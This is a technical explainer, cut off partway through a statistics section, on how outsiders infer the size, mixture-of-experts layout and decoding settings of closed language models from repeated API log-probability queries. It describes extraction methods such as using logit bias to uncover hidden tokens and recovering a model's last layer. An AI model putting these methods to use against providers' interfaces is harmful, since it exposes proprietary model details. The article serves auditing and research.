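# Inferring the hidden structure of closed language models from repeated probability queries

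## What a closed model returns and what it hides

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. To write a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again and repeats. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and receive the reply. Outsiders can query a closed model in this way, but the company does not publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its architecture (the layout of the network).

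OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, hardware and training method, and Google's paper on PaLM-2 left out size and architecture (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). Yet many interfaces to closed models have returned probabilities along with the text, and these probabilities come directly from the network's last layer. With enough queries and some arithmetic, a user can work out details from them that the company chose not to publish.

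### Logits, probabilities and the shared constant

At each step the last layer produces one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the logit. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens, so it produces roughly 100,000 logits each time it adds a token. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Writing zᵢ for the logit of token i,

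pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model knows only three tokens and has just read "The sky is". Its logits might be 2, 1 and 0.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| clear | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| grey | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

The third column adds up to 11.107, and dividing each entry by that total gives the fourth. The last column holds the natural logarithm of each probability, the log-probability or "logprob", which is the form in which interfaces usually return it. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

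log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The second term sums over the whole vocabulary, so it's the same for every token at that position, and each log-probability is the token's logit minus this constant. Here the constant is log 11.107, or 2.408.

The constant hides the absolute level of the logits. Adding 10 to all three logits in the table leaves every probability unchanged. But the constant cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. In the table, −0.408 minus −1.408 is 1, and so is 2 minus 1. An outsider can sometimes recover the constant too. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues search for the value that, when added to every log-probability, gives numbers that a particular number format can represent.

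AI Singapore's *Avoidable and Unavoidable Randomness in GPT-4o* describes prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o to flip a coin and answer only Heads or Tails. In one reply, "Heads" had a log-probability of −0.038 (96.3%), and "T", the first fragment of "Tails", had −3.288 (3.7%). The logit for "Heads" was therefore 3.25 higher than the logit for "T", although the reply included neither logit.

### What the interface lets a customer adjust

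OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat interface, lists three relevant settings. Temperature, which runs from 0 to 2, divides every logit before the softmax. At temperature 2 the three toy probabilities flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at 0.5 they sharpen to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Division by 0 is undefined, so at temperature 0 the software takes the token with the highest logit.

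Whether temperature also changes the returned log-probabilities depends on the interface. It did not change them in the GPT-4o test. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an interface where it does, so the difference between two log-probabilities is the logit difference divided by the temperature.

A top-token list gives the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI returns up to 20. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 23% of those they could reach returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities.

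Logit bias lets a customer add a number, from −100 to 100 at OpenAI, to the logit of a chosen token. Customers normally use it to ban or force a word, but it can also reveal hidden tokens. Suppose the toy interface lists only the top two tokens, so "grey" doesn't appear. Adding 5 to its logit changes the list to "grey" at −0.066 and "blue" at −3.066. "Grey" is now 3 above "blue", so without the added 5 it is 2 below, which matches the table. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every logit difference for that prompt.

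A bias on "grey" changes the shared constant but not the difference between "blue" and "clear". Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* after finding that OpenAI's interface sometimes returned different numbers for the same request. They assumed that a few slightly different copies of the model were answering, and identified which copy had replied by the difference between the top two unbiased tokens.

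Providers have since restricted access. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial interfaces now return only the log-probability of the chosen token and no longer accept a logit bias. The web version of the paper by Zhang and his co-authors, *precision extraction*, reports that none of the current frontier models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic expose log-probabilities at all. These accounts don't quite match, and OpenAI's page doesn't resolve the difference, because it still lists all three settings but warns that support varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

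### The hidden facts

The hidden dimension is the length of h, the vector from which the last layer computes the logits. The logits are z = Wh, where W is a matrix with one row per token. The vector h is much shorter than the list of logits. For example, Meta's LLaMA models, whose design is public, have hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000. This difference limits the rank of the logits, which makes the hidden dimension recoverable. Depth is the number of layers between the input and h, and the parameter count is the number of learned weights. Ellis and colleagues note that the hidden dimension, depth and parameter count together determine what a model costs to run, how much memory it takes and how capable it is.

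Outsiders would also like to know whether the model is a mixture of experts, how many experts it has if so, and what number format it uses. The format determines how many bits store each number and which values can occur. Companies rarely disclose whether they serve a model in a compressed format.

In an ordinary "dense" network, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large block of the layer with many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two open models, the larger of which has 128 experts in each such layer. A small component called the router multiplies the token's current vector by a matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the four highest scores and applies a softmax only to those, which gives four weights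 that add up to 1. The four chosen experts process the token, and the layer multiplies their outputs by these weights and adds them up.

The next layer uses its own router to choose from its own 128 experts. A token's routing path is the full list of experts chosen for it across all layers. One layer allows 10,668,000 different selections of four experts from 128. Some designs also cap the number of tokens that an expert may process from one batch (the set of requests that a server handles together).

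Despite the name, developers don't assign each expert a subject. The design is attractive because the model can hold far more weights than it uses on any one token, though all of them must still be in memory. *Tying the Loop*, a 2026 paper on sharing experts between layers, reports pools of 128 experts in Qwen3, 256 in DeepSeek-V3 and 384 in Kimi-K2, all large open models. *SLEM* (2026) gives fuller specifications for three smaller models.

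| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Layers | Experts per expert layer | Experts used per token | Hidden dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 16 | 64 | 8 | 2,048 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 8.3 billion | 1.5 billion | 24 | 32 | 4 | 2,048 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 21 billion | 3 billion | 28 | 64, plus 2 shared | 6, plus 2 shared | 2,560 |

Nearly all of such a model's weights are in its experts. Each OLMoE expert has an inner width of 1,024. An expert of the usual type consists of three matrices, here 2,048 by 1,024 each, which together hold about 6.3 million weights. With 64 experts in each of 16 layers, the experts account for 6.4 billion of the model's 6.9 billion weights.

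The table also shows why knowing one hidden fact about a model isn't enough to work out the others. OLMoE and LFM2 both have a hidden dimension of 2,048, but OLMoE has twice as many experts per layer and LFM2 has 50% more layers. Pythia-1.4B, a dense model with 1.4 billion parameters, also has a hidden dimension of 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues make the same point about their work on GPT-3.5-turbo, cautioning that the hidden dimension suggests how many parameters are active, but a mixture of experts could have many more in total.

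Even the basic design of a closed model is usually unknown. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) covers 21 closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and treats each as a possible mixture of experts because outsiders can't tell which are dense.

### Who wants to know, and who objects

The most practical reason is auditing. A customer who pays for a particular model cannot easily check that the provider still serves it. Chauvin and colleagues list ways the model might change without notice. The provider may switch to a compressed version to save money or send traffic to a lighter model at peak times, or an insider may tamper with the model. Finlayson and colleagues add the case of a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of its licence.

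Researchers and competitors both want to know how large closed models are. If one closed model outperforms another, researchers can't tell whether better training or greater size explains it unless they know the sizes. When developers don't disclose them, researchers rely on figures of uncertain origin. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation, based its analysis of the economics of serving GPT-4 on 16 experts, two active per token, and 1.8 trillion parameters, but cited no source for those numbers.

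That last group is a large part of why providers object. OpenAI said it withheld details of GPT-4 because of the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. Safety is a concern because a model is easier to attack when more is known about it. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them what the interfaces leaked.

Finlayson and colleagues think this is the wrong response. They argue that knowing the hidden dimension doesn't let a rival reconstruct the weights or improve its own model, but does give customers a way to hold the provider to account. They are probably right about the hidden dimension alone. The companies' worry is harder to dismiss when more than that one number leaks, which had already happened. Carlini and colleagues had extracted the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates,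 for under $20.

### Two reasons to ask the same thing again

Repeated queries serve two quite different purposes, and confusing them leads to mistakes later on.

If the interface returns only text, an outsider can still estimate a probability by asking many times and counting. Suppose a token has true probability p and the outsider draws n independent replies. The observed share will typically miss p by about one standard error,

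sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.014, so the observed fraction will usually be between 0.67 and 0.73. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

The method works poorly for rare tokens. A token with p = 0.0001 appears an average of 0.1 times in 1,000 draws, so about nine in ten such samples won't contain it. Estimating its probability to within 10% of its value takes around a million draws. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies other ways to estimate such probabilities for this reason.

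Log-probabilities make counting replies unnecessary. In the GPT-4o test, ten coin flips gave nine Heads, an estimate of 90% with a standard error of several points. A single request for the top-token list gave 96.3%. The list also included tokens with a probability of about 3 in 100 million, which would appear on average once in about 32 million replies. The method also works for longer texts, because the log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses that sum to calculate, in one pass through the model, how likely the model is to reproduce a given training text, instead of prompting it repeatedly and counting the successes.

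Repetition is also useful when the log-probability is already available, because identical requests often return different numbers. In ten identical coin-flip requests with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed (the setting meant to make random choices repeatable), GPT-4o gave "Heads" a probability of 96.27% eight times, 85.19% once and 98.90% once. AI Singapore counts 42 distinct values across 10,000 requests.

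This variation is a change in the token distribution itself, not the sampling error in the formula above, which comes from counting replies. Chauvin and colleagues distinguish this unintentional randomness from the deliberate randomness of picking a token. They attribute it to the other requests in the batch and to differences in the hardware and software that handle each request. They treat each returned log-probability as a draw from a distribution, whose spread and shape provide new data about the whole serving system, not only the model.

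If the probability of "Heads" jumps independently between 85% and 99% from one request to the next, counting replies at temperature 1 would never reveal it. The string of Heads and Tails looks exactly like the output of a coin with a fixed bias equal to the average, however long the string. At temperature 0, plain text can reveal such changes, because the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so a different answer to the same prompt means that the logits have changed.

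## 2023: Repeated answers and the mixture-of-experts explanation

For most of 2023, GPT-4's interface returned text without log-probabilities, but outsiders could still send the same prompt many times and compare the replies. This worked fairly well for studying how the software picks a token from the probabilities. Outsiders also used the replies to argue that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, but the support for that claim was much weaker.

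### Recovering the sampling settings

Software that samples from a language model usually removes the unlikely tokens first, because sampling from the full distribution can produce erratic text. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

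In the three-token example, "blue" had a probability of 0.665, "clear" 0.245 and "grey" 0.090. Top-k sampling with k = 2 removes "grey". Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 removes it too, because "blue" and "clear" already reach 0.910. Since "grey" never appears either way, repeating this one prompt can't show which method is in use. Comparing several prompts can, because top-k sampling always keeps the same number of tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps more when the model spreads its probability more widely.

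Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues turned this into a procedure in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023). To find k, they wrote one prompt asking for random nouns and another asking for random adverbs, each with 16 examples. They collected 100 replies to each, kept only the first word and counted the distinct words. They then added replies in rounds of 100 until the two counts matched and every word had appeared at least twice, or until they had 3,200 replies per prompt. The matching count is the estimate of k. If the counts stay far apart no matter how many replies are collected, the system isn't using top-k sampling.

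The number of replies needed comes from the coupon collector problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to see every item in a set. If all k surviving tokens are equally likely, 2k log k draws will reveal them all with probability at least 1 − 1/k. That is about 295 draws for k = 40 and about 3,420 for k = 300. The latter is slightly more than the limit of 3,200, which probably explains why the estimates got worse above 300.

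Estimating p is harder because it requires a reference model whose probabilities are available. If thousands of replies to the prompt "She came to visit in the month of" contain only eight different months, the researchers add up the eight highest month probabilities in the reference model. The sum is an upper bound on p because nucleus sampling keeps adding tokens until their total probability is at least p. They collected 3,000 replies to this prompt and 3,000 to one about dates in March, then averaged the two bounds.

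They tested both procedures on models whose settings they controlled, with 100 randomly chosen values of k (from 1 to 500) and 100 of p (from 0 to 1) for each model.

| Model tested | k exactly right | k within 5 | p within 0.05, GPT-2 as reference | p within 0.05, GPT-3 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 28% | 76% | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 44% | 80% | 82% | 7% |
| BLOOM-3B | 0% | 71% | 77% | 7% |
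| Pythia-2.7B | 22% | 81% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | not tested | not tested | 23% | 51% |

The estimates of k are usually close, though seldom exact. The estimates of p depend almost entirely on the reference model. GPT-2 worked well as a reference for other small open models but poorly for GPT-3, and GPT-3 was useless as a reference for the small models.

Nobody outside OpenAI had the right reference for ChatGPT, so Ippolito and colleagues compared its answers with those of five versions of GPT-3 and used the closest match. Four prompts gave values for p of 0.84, 0.74, 0.79 and 0.86, an average of 0.81, which they couldn't check. The values differ by up to 0.12, so even the first decimal place is doubtful. When asked repeatedly for the roll of a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. Truncation would produce that result, but so would a model that gave some numbers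 very low probability. The researchers had already seen how hard it is to get an even spread from a model. When a list of random digits happened to end in "2 4 6", the next digit was nearly always 8.

*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023), by a different group, also recovered decoding settings without direct access to probabilities, and covered systems that combine several methods.

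All of this assumes that the probabilities stay the same from one request to the next. Ippolito and colleagues describe a hypothetical service that breaks this assumption by sending each request to one of several servers at random, where every server runs a slightly different model and always picks the most likely token. An outsider would see a small set of replies recurring and conclude that the service used top-k sampling, although no server was sampling.

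### GPT-4 at temperature 0

Temperature 0 removes the random choice of token, so identical prompts should produce identical replies. GPT-4's users found that they often didn't.

*你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?* (roughly, "What makes GPT-4's output so random?"), an article on the Chinese AI news site 机器之心, traces the complaint back before GPT-4, to a 2021 question on OpenAI's forum about Codex, the company's programming model. In that thread, *A question on determinism*, one reply blamed the arithmetic of GPUs, the chips that run these models. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and GPUs don't always add in the same order.

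These differences are tiny and usually don't affect the text. But if the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 50.01% and 49.99%, a tiny change in the logits can swap their order. Later tokens depend on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may then differ too.

According to 机器之心, OpenAI's staff said at a developers' round table that they were confused about it too, and suspected bugs or some non-determinism in optimised floating-point calculations.

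On 4 August 2023, the developer Sherman Chann proposed a different cause on his blog. According to Best of AI's summary, *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* (2023), which keeps the title of his post, Chann argued that GPT-4 is a sparse mixture of experts, meaning that it uses only a few of its experts for each token. He thought its answers vary because the server processes different customers' requests together, not because of a bug or rounding.

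### The leaks behind the premise

OpenAI had never said that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts. The claim came from people who said they had heard about the design, none of whom had learned it by probing the model.

George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company Comma.ai, said on the Latent Space podcast in June 2023 that GPT-4 is an "eight-way mixture model" with 220 billion parameters "in each head", and that it performs 16 inferences. He cited no source. In the show notes to the episode, *Commoditizing the Petaflop* (2023), Latent Space asked listeners not to obsess over the GPT-4 discussion because it was "mostly rumor". Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the machine-learning library PyTorch, then wrote on Twitter that he "might have heard the same".

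On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) gave a fuller account in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They attributed it to "many sources" without naming any, and put the architectural details behind a paywall. The details soon leaked onto Twitter and Pastebin. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) lists them: about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, and 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two experts used on each pass.

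The two accounts disagree on the number of experts but nearly agree on the total number of parameters. Eight times 220 billion is 1.76 trillion, and sixteen times 111 billion is 1.78 trillion. Two experts of 111 billion also add up to 222 billion, close to Hotz's figure of 220 billion, so he may have been passing on a garbled version of the same information. If that guess is right, both accounts come from the same rumour.

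The 1.8 trillion figure gained further support in 2024, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred to a "1.8T GPT-MoE" in a presentation. Many people took this to be GPT-4. Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* notes that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the original leak. The leaks may well be accurate, and several people who might have had inside information found them credible, but they remain unconfirmed, and Chann's argument can't be more certain than they are.

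### How other people's requests could change an answer

Servers batch requests because this makes better use of the hardware, and the router assigns the tokens of the whole batch to experts, whichever customer they came from. Some hardware needs to know in advance how much work each expert will do, which is why developers often cap the number of tokens per expert. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, calculate this cap, the expert capacity, as

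expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

Their design sends each token to a single expert. In a layer with 8 experts, an even split of a 64-token batch would give each expert 8 tokens, and a capacity factor of 1.25 raises the limit to 10. If the router sends 11 tokens to the same expert, that expert processes 10 and the layer drops the eleventh.

A dropped token stays in the text, but the expert does not process it. Each layer has a residual connection, which carries the token's vector x around the expert and adds it to the expert's output. The token normally leaves the layer as x + gE(x), where E(x) is the expert's output and g is the router's weight. If the layer drops the token, the next layer receives only x.

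Suppose the eleventh token comes from one customer's prompt and the other ten from strangers' requests. The customer sends the same prompt again, and this time only six other tokens choose that expert, so it processes the customer's token. This changes the token's vector, which changes the later layers' calculations and the final logits. If two candidates for the next token were nearly tied, the reply may change too.

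In a batch this small, overflow would be common even if tokens were assigned to experts at random. The number assigned to any one expert would average 8, with a standard deviation of about 2.6, and would exceed 10 about 17% of the time. On average the layer would drop about three of the 64 tokens. In a batch of 6,400 tokens with the same settings, the average is 800 and the limit is 1,000, so random assignment would almost never fill an expert. Overflow in a batch that large requires a disproportionate share of tokens to go to the same expert, which can happen if, say, many customers are asking for code at once.

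Developers try to prevent this by training the router to spread tokens evenly. Fedus and colleagues typically saw layers drop fewer than 1% of tokens. But a 100-token prompt passing through 30 such layers has 3,000 chances to lose an expert, so a rate of 0.5% would mean 15 losses. Developers may also tolerate dropped tokens, since they seem to do little harm to average quality. *ST-MoE*, a 2022 paper on sparse models, found that dropping 10–15% of tokens during fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) made no material difference to quality. It measured average performance, which can stay the same while individual replies change.

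The details depend on the software. If each token uses k experts, the capacity is multiplied by k, so the limit in the example would be 20 with two experts per token. Simple routers fill places in the order tokens appear in the batch. One method in *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) keeps the tokens the router scored highest and drops the rest. In both cases, whether a token gets a place depends on the other tokens in the batch.

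Chann took the point from a paragraph by Google DeepMind researchers that was not about OpenAI. In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) proposed a new type of layer, which they tested mainly on images. They claimed, as one advantage, that it avoids competition between inputs. In existing sparse designs with capacity limits, they wrote, tokens from different inputs compete for places in the experts, so the output is repeatable for a whole batch but not for each input in it. The router makes the same choices if the server runs exactly the same batch twice, but may make different ones if the server puts the same request into a different batch.

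*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) later supported the general mechanism by showing, in a toy setting, that other requests in a batch can change a mixture-of-experts model's output. The experiment required adding a capacity limit to the open model Mixtral, because its standard version has none. So even if GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, Chann's explanation works only if OpenAI also set a capacity limit that requests reach. The leaked details that The Decoder lists don't include one.

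### Chann's test

Chann compared GPT-4 with older OpenAI models. He requested 30 completions of the same prompt at temperature 0, each up to 128 tokens long, and counted the distinct ones. He did this three times for each model.

| Model | Mean number of unique completions out of 30 |
|---|---|
| gpt-4 | 11.67 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 3.67 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3.00 |
| davinci | 1 |

GPT-4's answers varied about three times as much as gpt-3.5-turbo's, while davinci, the original GPT-3, didn't vary at all. One might expect rounding alone to affect all of OpenAI's models to a similar degree. Chann concluded that GPT-4's experts were responsible, and speculated that gpt-3.5-turbo might be a mixture of experts too.

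The gap between GPT-4 and the others is too large to put down to chance, even with three attempts. It is less clear what the gap means, because the number of unique completions poorly measures how much the logits vary. One changed token early in a reply makes the whole completion count as different.

A rough calculation shows how much the length of the completions matters. Suppose each new token has a small probability q of departing from the usual reply, and every completion that departs ends up unique. The share of completions that match the usual reply for all 128 tokens is then (1 − q)¹²⁸. To produce GPT-4's 11.67 unique completions out of 30, q has to be about 0.0034, or one departure in every 290 tokens. For gpt-3.5-turbo it is about one in 1,400, and for text-davinci-003 about one in 1,900. These figures are only illustrative, since some departures lead to the same alternative reply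 and most happen where two tokens are nearly tied. But they show that GPT-4 could produce that many unique completions while choosing the usual token more than 99% of the time.

Differences that small have many possible causes, because these models differ in more than architecture. Their training affects how often the top two tokens are nearly tied. Training a model to write varied, conversational prose may make near-ties more common. Davinci was not trained as a chat assistant, and text from a model that always takes the top token tends to be repetitive, as Ippolito and colleagues remark. Once a model is repeating itself, the top token is usually much more probable than the alternatives, so a little noise in the logits won't change which token is chosen. Davinci's perfect score could therefore reflect predictable text as much as a dense architecture.

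The models probably also ran on different numbers of chips, with different software and different amounts of traffic. Any of these could change the rounding. For example, a change in batch size can change the order of additions even in a dense model, an explanation that researchers developed in detail in 2025. Like Chann's explanation, it starts from the idea that other customers' requests affect the result, but it does not depend on a mixture-of-experts design.

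The inference about gpt-3.5-turbo is even weaker. For GPT-4, Chann used outside reports of a mixture of experts to explain the variation. For gpt-3.5-turbo, he inferred the architecture from the variation, which works only if dense models vary much less. His figures don't establish this. Gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 3.67 unique completions and text-davinci-003 averaged 3.00, a difference of two completions over all three attempts. If gpt-3.5-turbo's variation is evidence of a mixture of experts, the evidence for text-davinci-003 is nearly as strong.

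Users on OpenAI's forum were more cautious. In the thread *Why the API output is inconsistent*, one user listed competition for experts and the order of floating-point additions as the two leading theories. That seems fair given the evidence at the time. Both effects can also occur together, since a mixture-of-experts model rounds its numbers like any other model, and a small rounding difference can change which experts the router chooses when their scores are close.

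The test lacked an open model of known design. Fedus and colleagues had already released the weights of their Switch Transformers, so an experimenter could have run one on a fixed prompt, first alone and then in batches with other text, while recording which tokens its layers dropped. The experimenter could also have run a dense model on the same hardware to measure how much variation comes from rounding alone, and removed the Switch model's capacity limit to measure how much the experts add.

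Outsiders couldn't do any of this with GPT-4, because they had no control over the batch and saw only the final text. Losing an expert should usually move the logits much more than a rounding difference does, but either can change the output to the same word. Measuring the size of the change requires log-probabilities. When OpenAI began returning them for its chat models in late 2023, people started looking for clusters in the values.

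## From late 2023: Clustering repeated log-probabilities to count experts

OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Its older interface, which continued a piece of text instead of holding a conversation, already returned them. In *Logprobs in ChatCompletion?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer complained that their software relied on these values and was useless with the chat models. The chat interface at first listed at most five tokens per position, according to *Using logprobs* (2023), an OpenAI guide from the same month as the launch. The limit later rose to 20.

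When customers repeated a request, the returned log-probabilities sometimes fell into separate clusters. If the model was a mixture of experts and its experts caused the variation, each cluster might correspond to one expert, and the number of clusters would then be the number of experts.

Counting the clusters is feasible but fiddly. Clusters are different from experts, though, and nobody seems to have shown that the number of experts can be inferred from the number of clusters.

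### What customers saw

In another forum thread, *Non-deterministic probabilities for first generated token in chat.completion?*, a user kept the prompt, seed and temperature the same and found that the probability of "No" as the first token ranged from 51% to 97%.

The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are more useful than percentages for measuring such a change, because when only two tokens have any real chance, the log-odds equal the difference between those tokens' logits. Here they rose from about 0.04 to 3.5.

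Users disagreed about which models returned inconsistent log-probabilities. A customer in *Logprobs inconsistent between runs for 4o* reported wildly different values from GPT-4o but not from GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, and posted no figures. A reply in the first thread said that GPT-4 Turbo's values also varied, but that those from the old GPT-3 models never had in hundreds of trials.

That last claim is wrong for at least one of them. *Possible bug?* is a thread from before the chat interface returned log-probabilities. In it, a user sent the prompt "My favorite food is" ten times to babbage, a small GPT-3 model. The token " a" had a log-probability of −3.6135 nine times and −3.6145 once. The difference between the log-probabilities of " pizza" and " a" also changed, from 0.314 to 0.320, so the logits themselves had changed.

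Babbage therefore produced two clusters, even though OpenAI's published description of GPT-3 includes no experts. The user suspected, and Finlayson and colleagues later assumed, that OpenAI was running a fixed set of slightly different copies of the model, in which case each cluster would correspond to a server rather than an expert.

Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks and saw its log-probabilities fluctuate around an average. The most detailed record comes from AI Singapore, which sent GPT-4o the coin-flip prompt 10,000 times and recorded the probability of "Heads". AI Singapore grouped the 42 distinct values into 12 clusters, starting a new cluster wherever two neighbouring values were more than 0.01 percentage points apart. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the probabilities.

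| Probability of "Heads" | Log-odds | Replies | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.19% | 1.75 | 259 | 3 |
| 88.07% | 2.00 | 33 | 2 |
| 92.40% | 2.50 | 8 | 3 |
| 92.41% | 2.50 | 30 | 3 |
| 93.99% | 2.75 | 4 | 1 |
| 95.26% | 3.00 | 36 | 1 |
| 96.27% | 3.25 | 6,027 | 2 |
| 97.07% | 3.50 | 112 | 8 |
| 97.70% | 3.75 | 8 | 4 |
| 98.20% | 4.00 | 440 | 6 |
| 98.59% | 4.25 | 794 | 6 |
| 98.90% | 4.50 | 2,249 | 3 |

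Six in ten replies fell into one cluster, and the smallest cluster had four. The log-odds are all within 0.003 of a multiple of 0.25. This suggests rounding, especially since Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's logits use a coarse 16-bit format.

OpenAI also returned a "system fingerprint" with each reply, a code identifying the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings in use. The 10,000 replies had only two fingerprints, and mostly the same set of probabilities appeared under both. A change of configuration therefore doesn't explain the clusters, although individual machines with the same fingerprint could still differ.

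AI Singapore suggested that the 12 clusters might be 12 experts. It also reported a widespread belief that GPT-4o had 8 or 16 experts, and found the small variations within the clusters puzzling. It ran the same prompt ten times on GPT-3.5-turbo and got seven distinct values between 99.58% and 99.80%, a range of only 0.22 percentage points but about 0.73 in log-odds.

AI Singapore took this as proof that something other than experts causes variation, reasoning that no one claims GPT-3.5-turbo is a mixture of experts. But Chann had speculated that it was. GPT-3.5-turbo's design is unpublished, so it can't serve as the dense model in the comparison.

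### From replies to a list of differences

AI Singapore clustered the probability of a single token with a single rule. A fuller procedure would go like this:

1. Fix the prompt and every setting, and request one token with the longest top-token list available.
2. Send the request n times.
3. Keep only the tokens that appear in every reply.
4. In each reply, choose the same reference token and subtract its log-probability from all the others.
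5. Merge exact duplicates, but keep a note of how often each occurred.
6. Group the remaining values with a clustering algorithm.
7. Choose the number of clusters, and estimate how many the sample missed.

One token is enough, and using only one avoids later tokens' dependence on earlier ones. It's also cheap. AI Singapore paid about a dollar per 30,000 requests, so its whole experiment would have cost around 33 cents.

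Keeping the prompt fixed is harder when other software assembles it. *Dense is byte-reproducible; MoE flips at near-ties*, an informal account of tests on open models, reports that reply length at first varied by 47% between supposedly identical runs. The test software had been inserting a file's modification time into the prompt. Removing this and similar details reduced the variation to 2.4%.

The n requests should be separate, because asking for several completions in one request may give the same observation several times. In *Possible bug?*, a user sent text-davinci-003 two copies of the prompt "Today is" and asked for two completions of each. Completions of the same copy had identical log-probabilities, but the log-probabilities differed between the two copies. The server probably processed each copy once and drew both completions from the result.

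Tokens near the bottom of the top-token list change between requests. AI Singapore published the full list of 20 for two of its requests, and 19 tokens appear in both, while "I" appears only in the first. Some tokens look the same on the page but differ by a space, so it is safer to match them by the byte values the interface returns.

The fourth step removes the shared constant. With "Heads" as the reference, five of the tokens in those two lists compare as follows.

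| Token | First request | Second request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | −3.250 | −4.500 | −1.250 |
| Sure | −12.500 | −14.250 | −1.750 |
| Head | −12.750 | −14.250 | −1.500 |
| Tail | −13.250 | −14.375 | −1.125 |
| Certainly | −13.500 | −14.000 | −0.500 |

Each token moved by a different amount relative to "Heads", and "Certainly" went from below "Sure" to above it. If only the constant had changed, the last column would be all zeros.

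The shared constant probably also explains the variation that puzzled AI Singapore. The log-probability of "Heads" includes this constant, so it shifts slightly whenever a rare token's logit does. In the first request, "Sure" had a probability of 0.00036%. If its logit moved by 0.125, the probability of "Heads" would change by about 0.00004 percentage points, which is roughly the difference between the two values in the 96.27% cluster. Together, those two values account for more than half of all replies. The difference between the log-probabilities of "Heads" and "T" wouldn't change, because subtraction cancels the constant.

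An analyst who looks only at "Heads" and "T" would treat those two values as one cluster, but including "Sure" would separate them into two clusters, 0.125 apart. Each extra token could split a cluster, so the count depends partly on how many tokens the analyst keeps.

### Choosing the number of clusters

An invented example makes the statistics easier to follow. Suppose that after merging duplicates, one token's differences from the reference are

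1.249, 1.250, 1.251, 0.875, 0.876

The log-probabilities form two obvious groups, about 0.37 apart. Standard clustering methods can find them, but all need some help from the analyst, and their weaknesses show on the real data.

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance. It places that many centres to minimise the total squared distance from each value to its nearest centre. With one centre the total is 0.168, with two it is 0.0000025, and with five it is zero. Adding centres never raises the lowest possible total, so the total alone can't determine how many to use. Analysts usually look for the point where the improvement levels off. If they choose too few centres, rare clusters are the first to be merged into others, because four stray replies out of 10,000 add little to the total whichever cluster they are assigned to.

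The silhouette score is one way to choose. For each value, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The value's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

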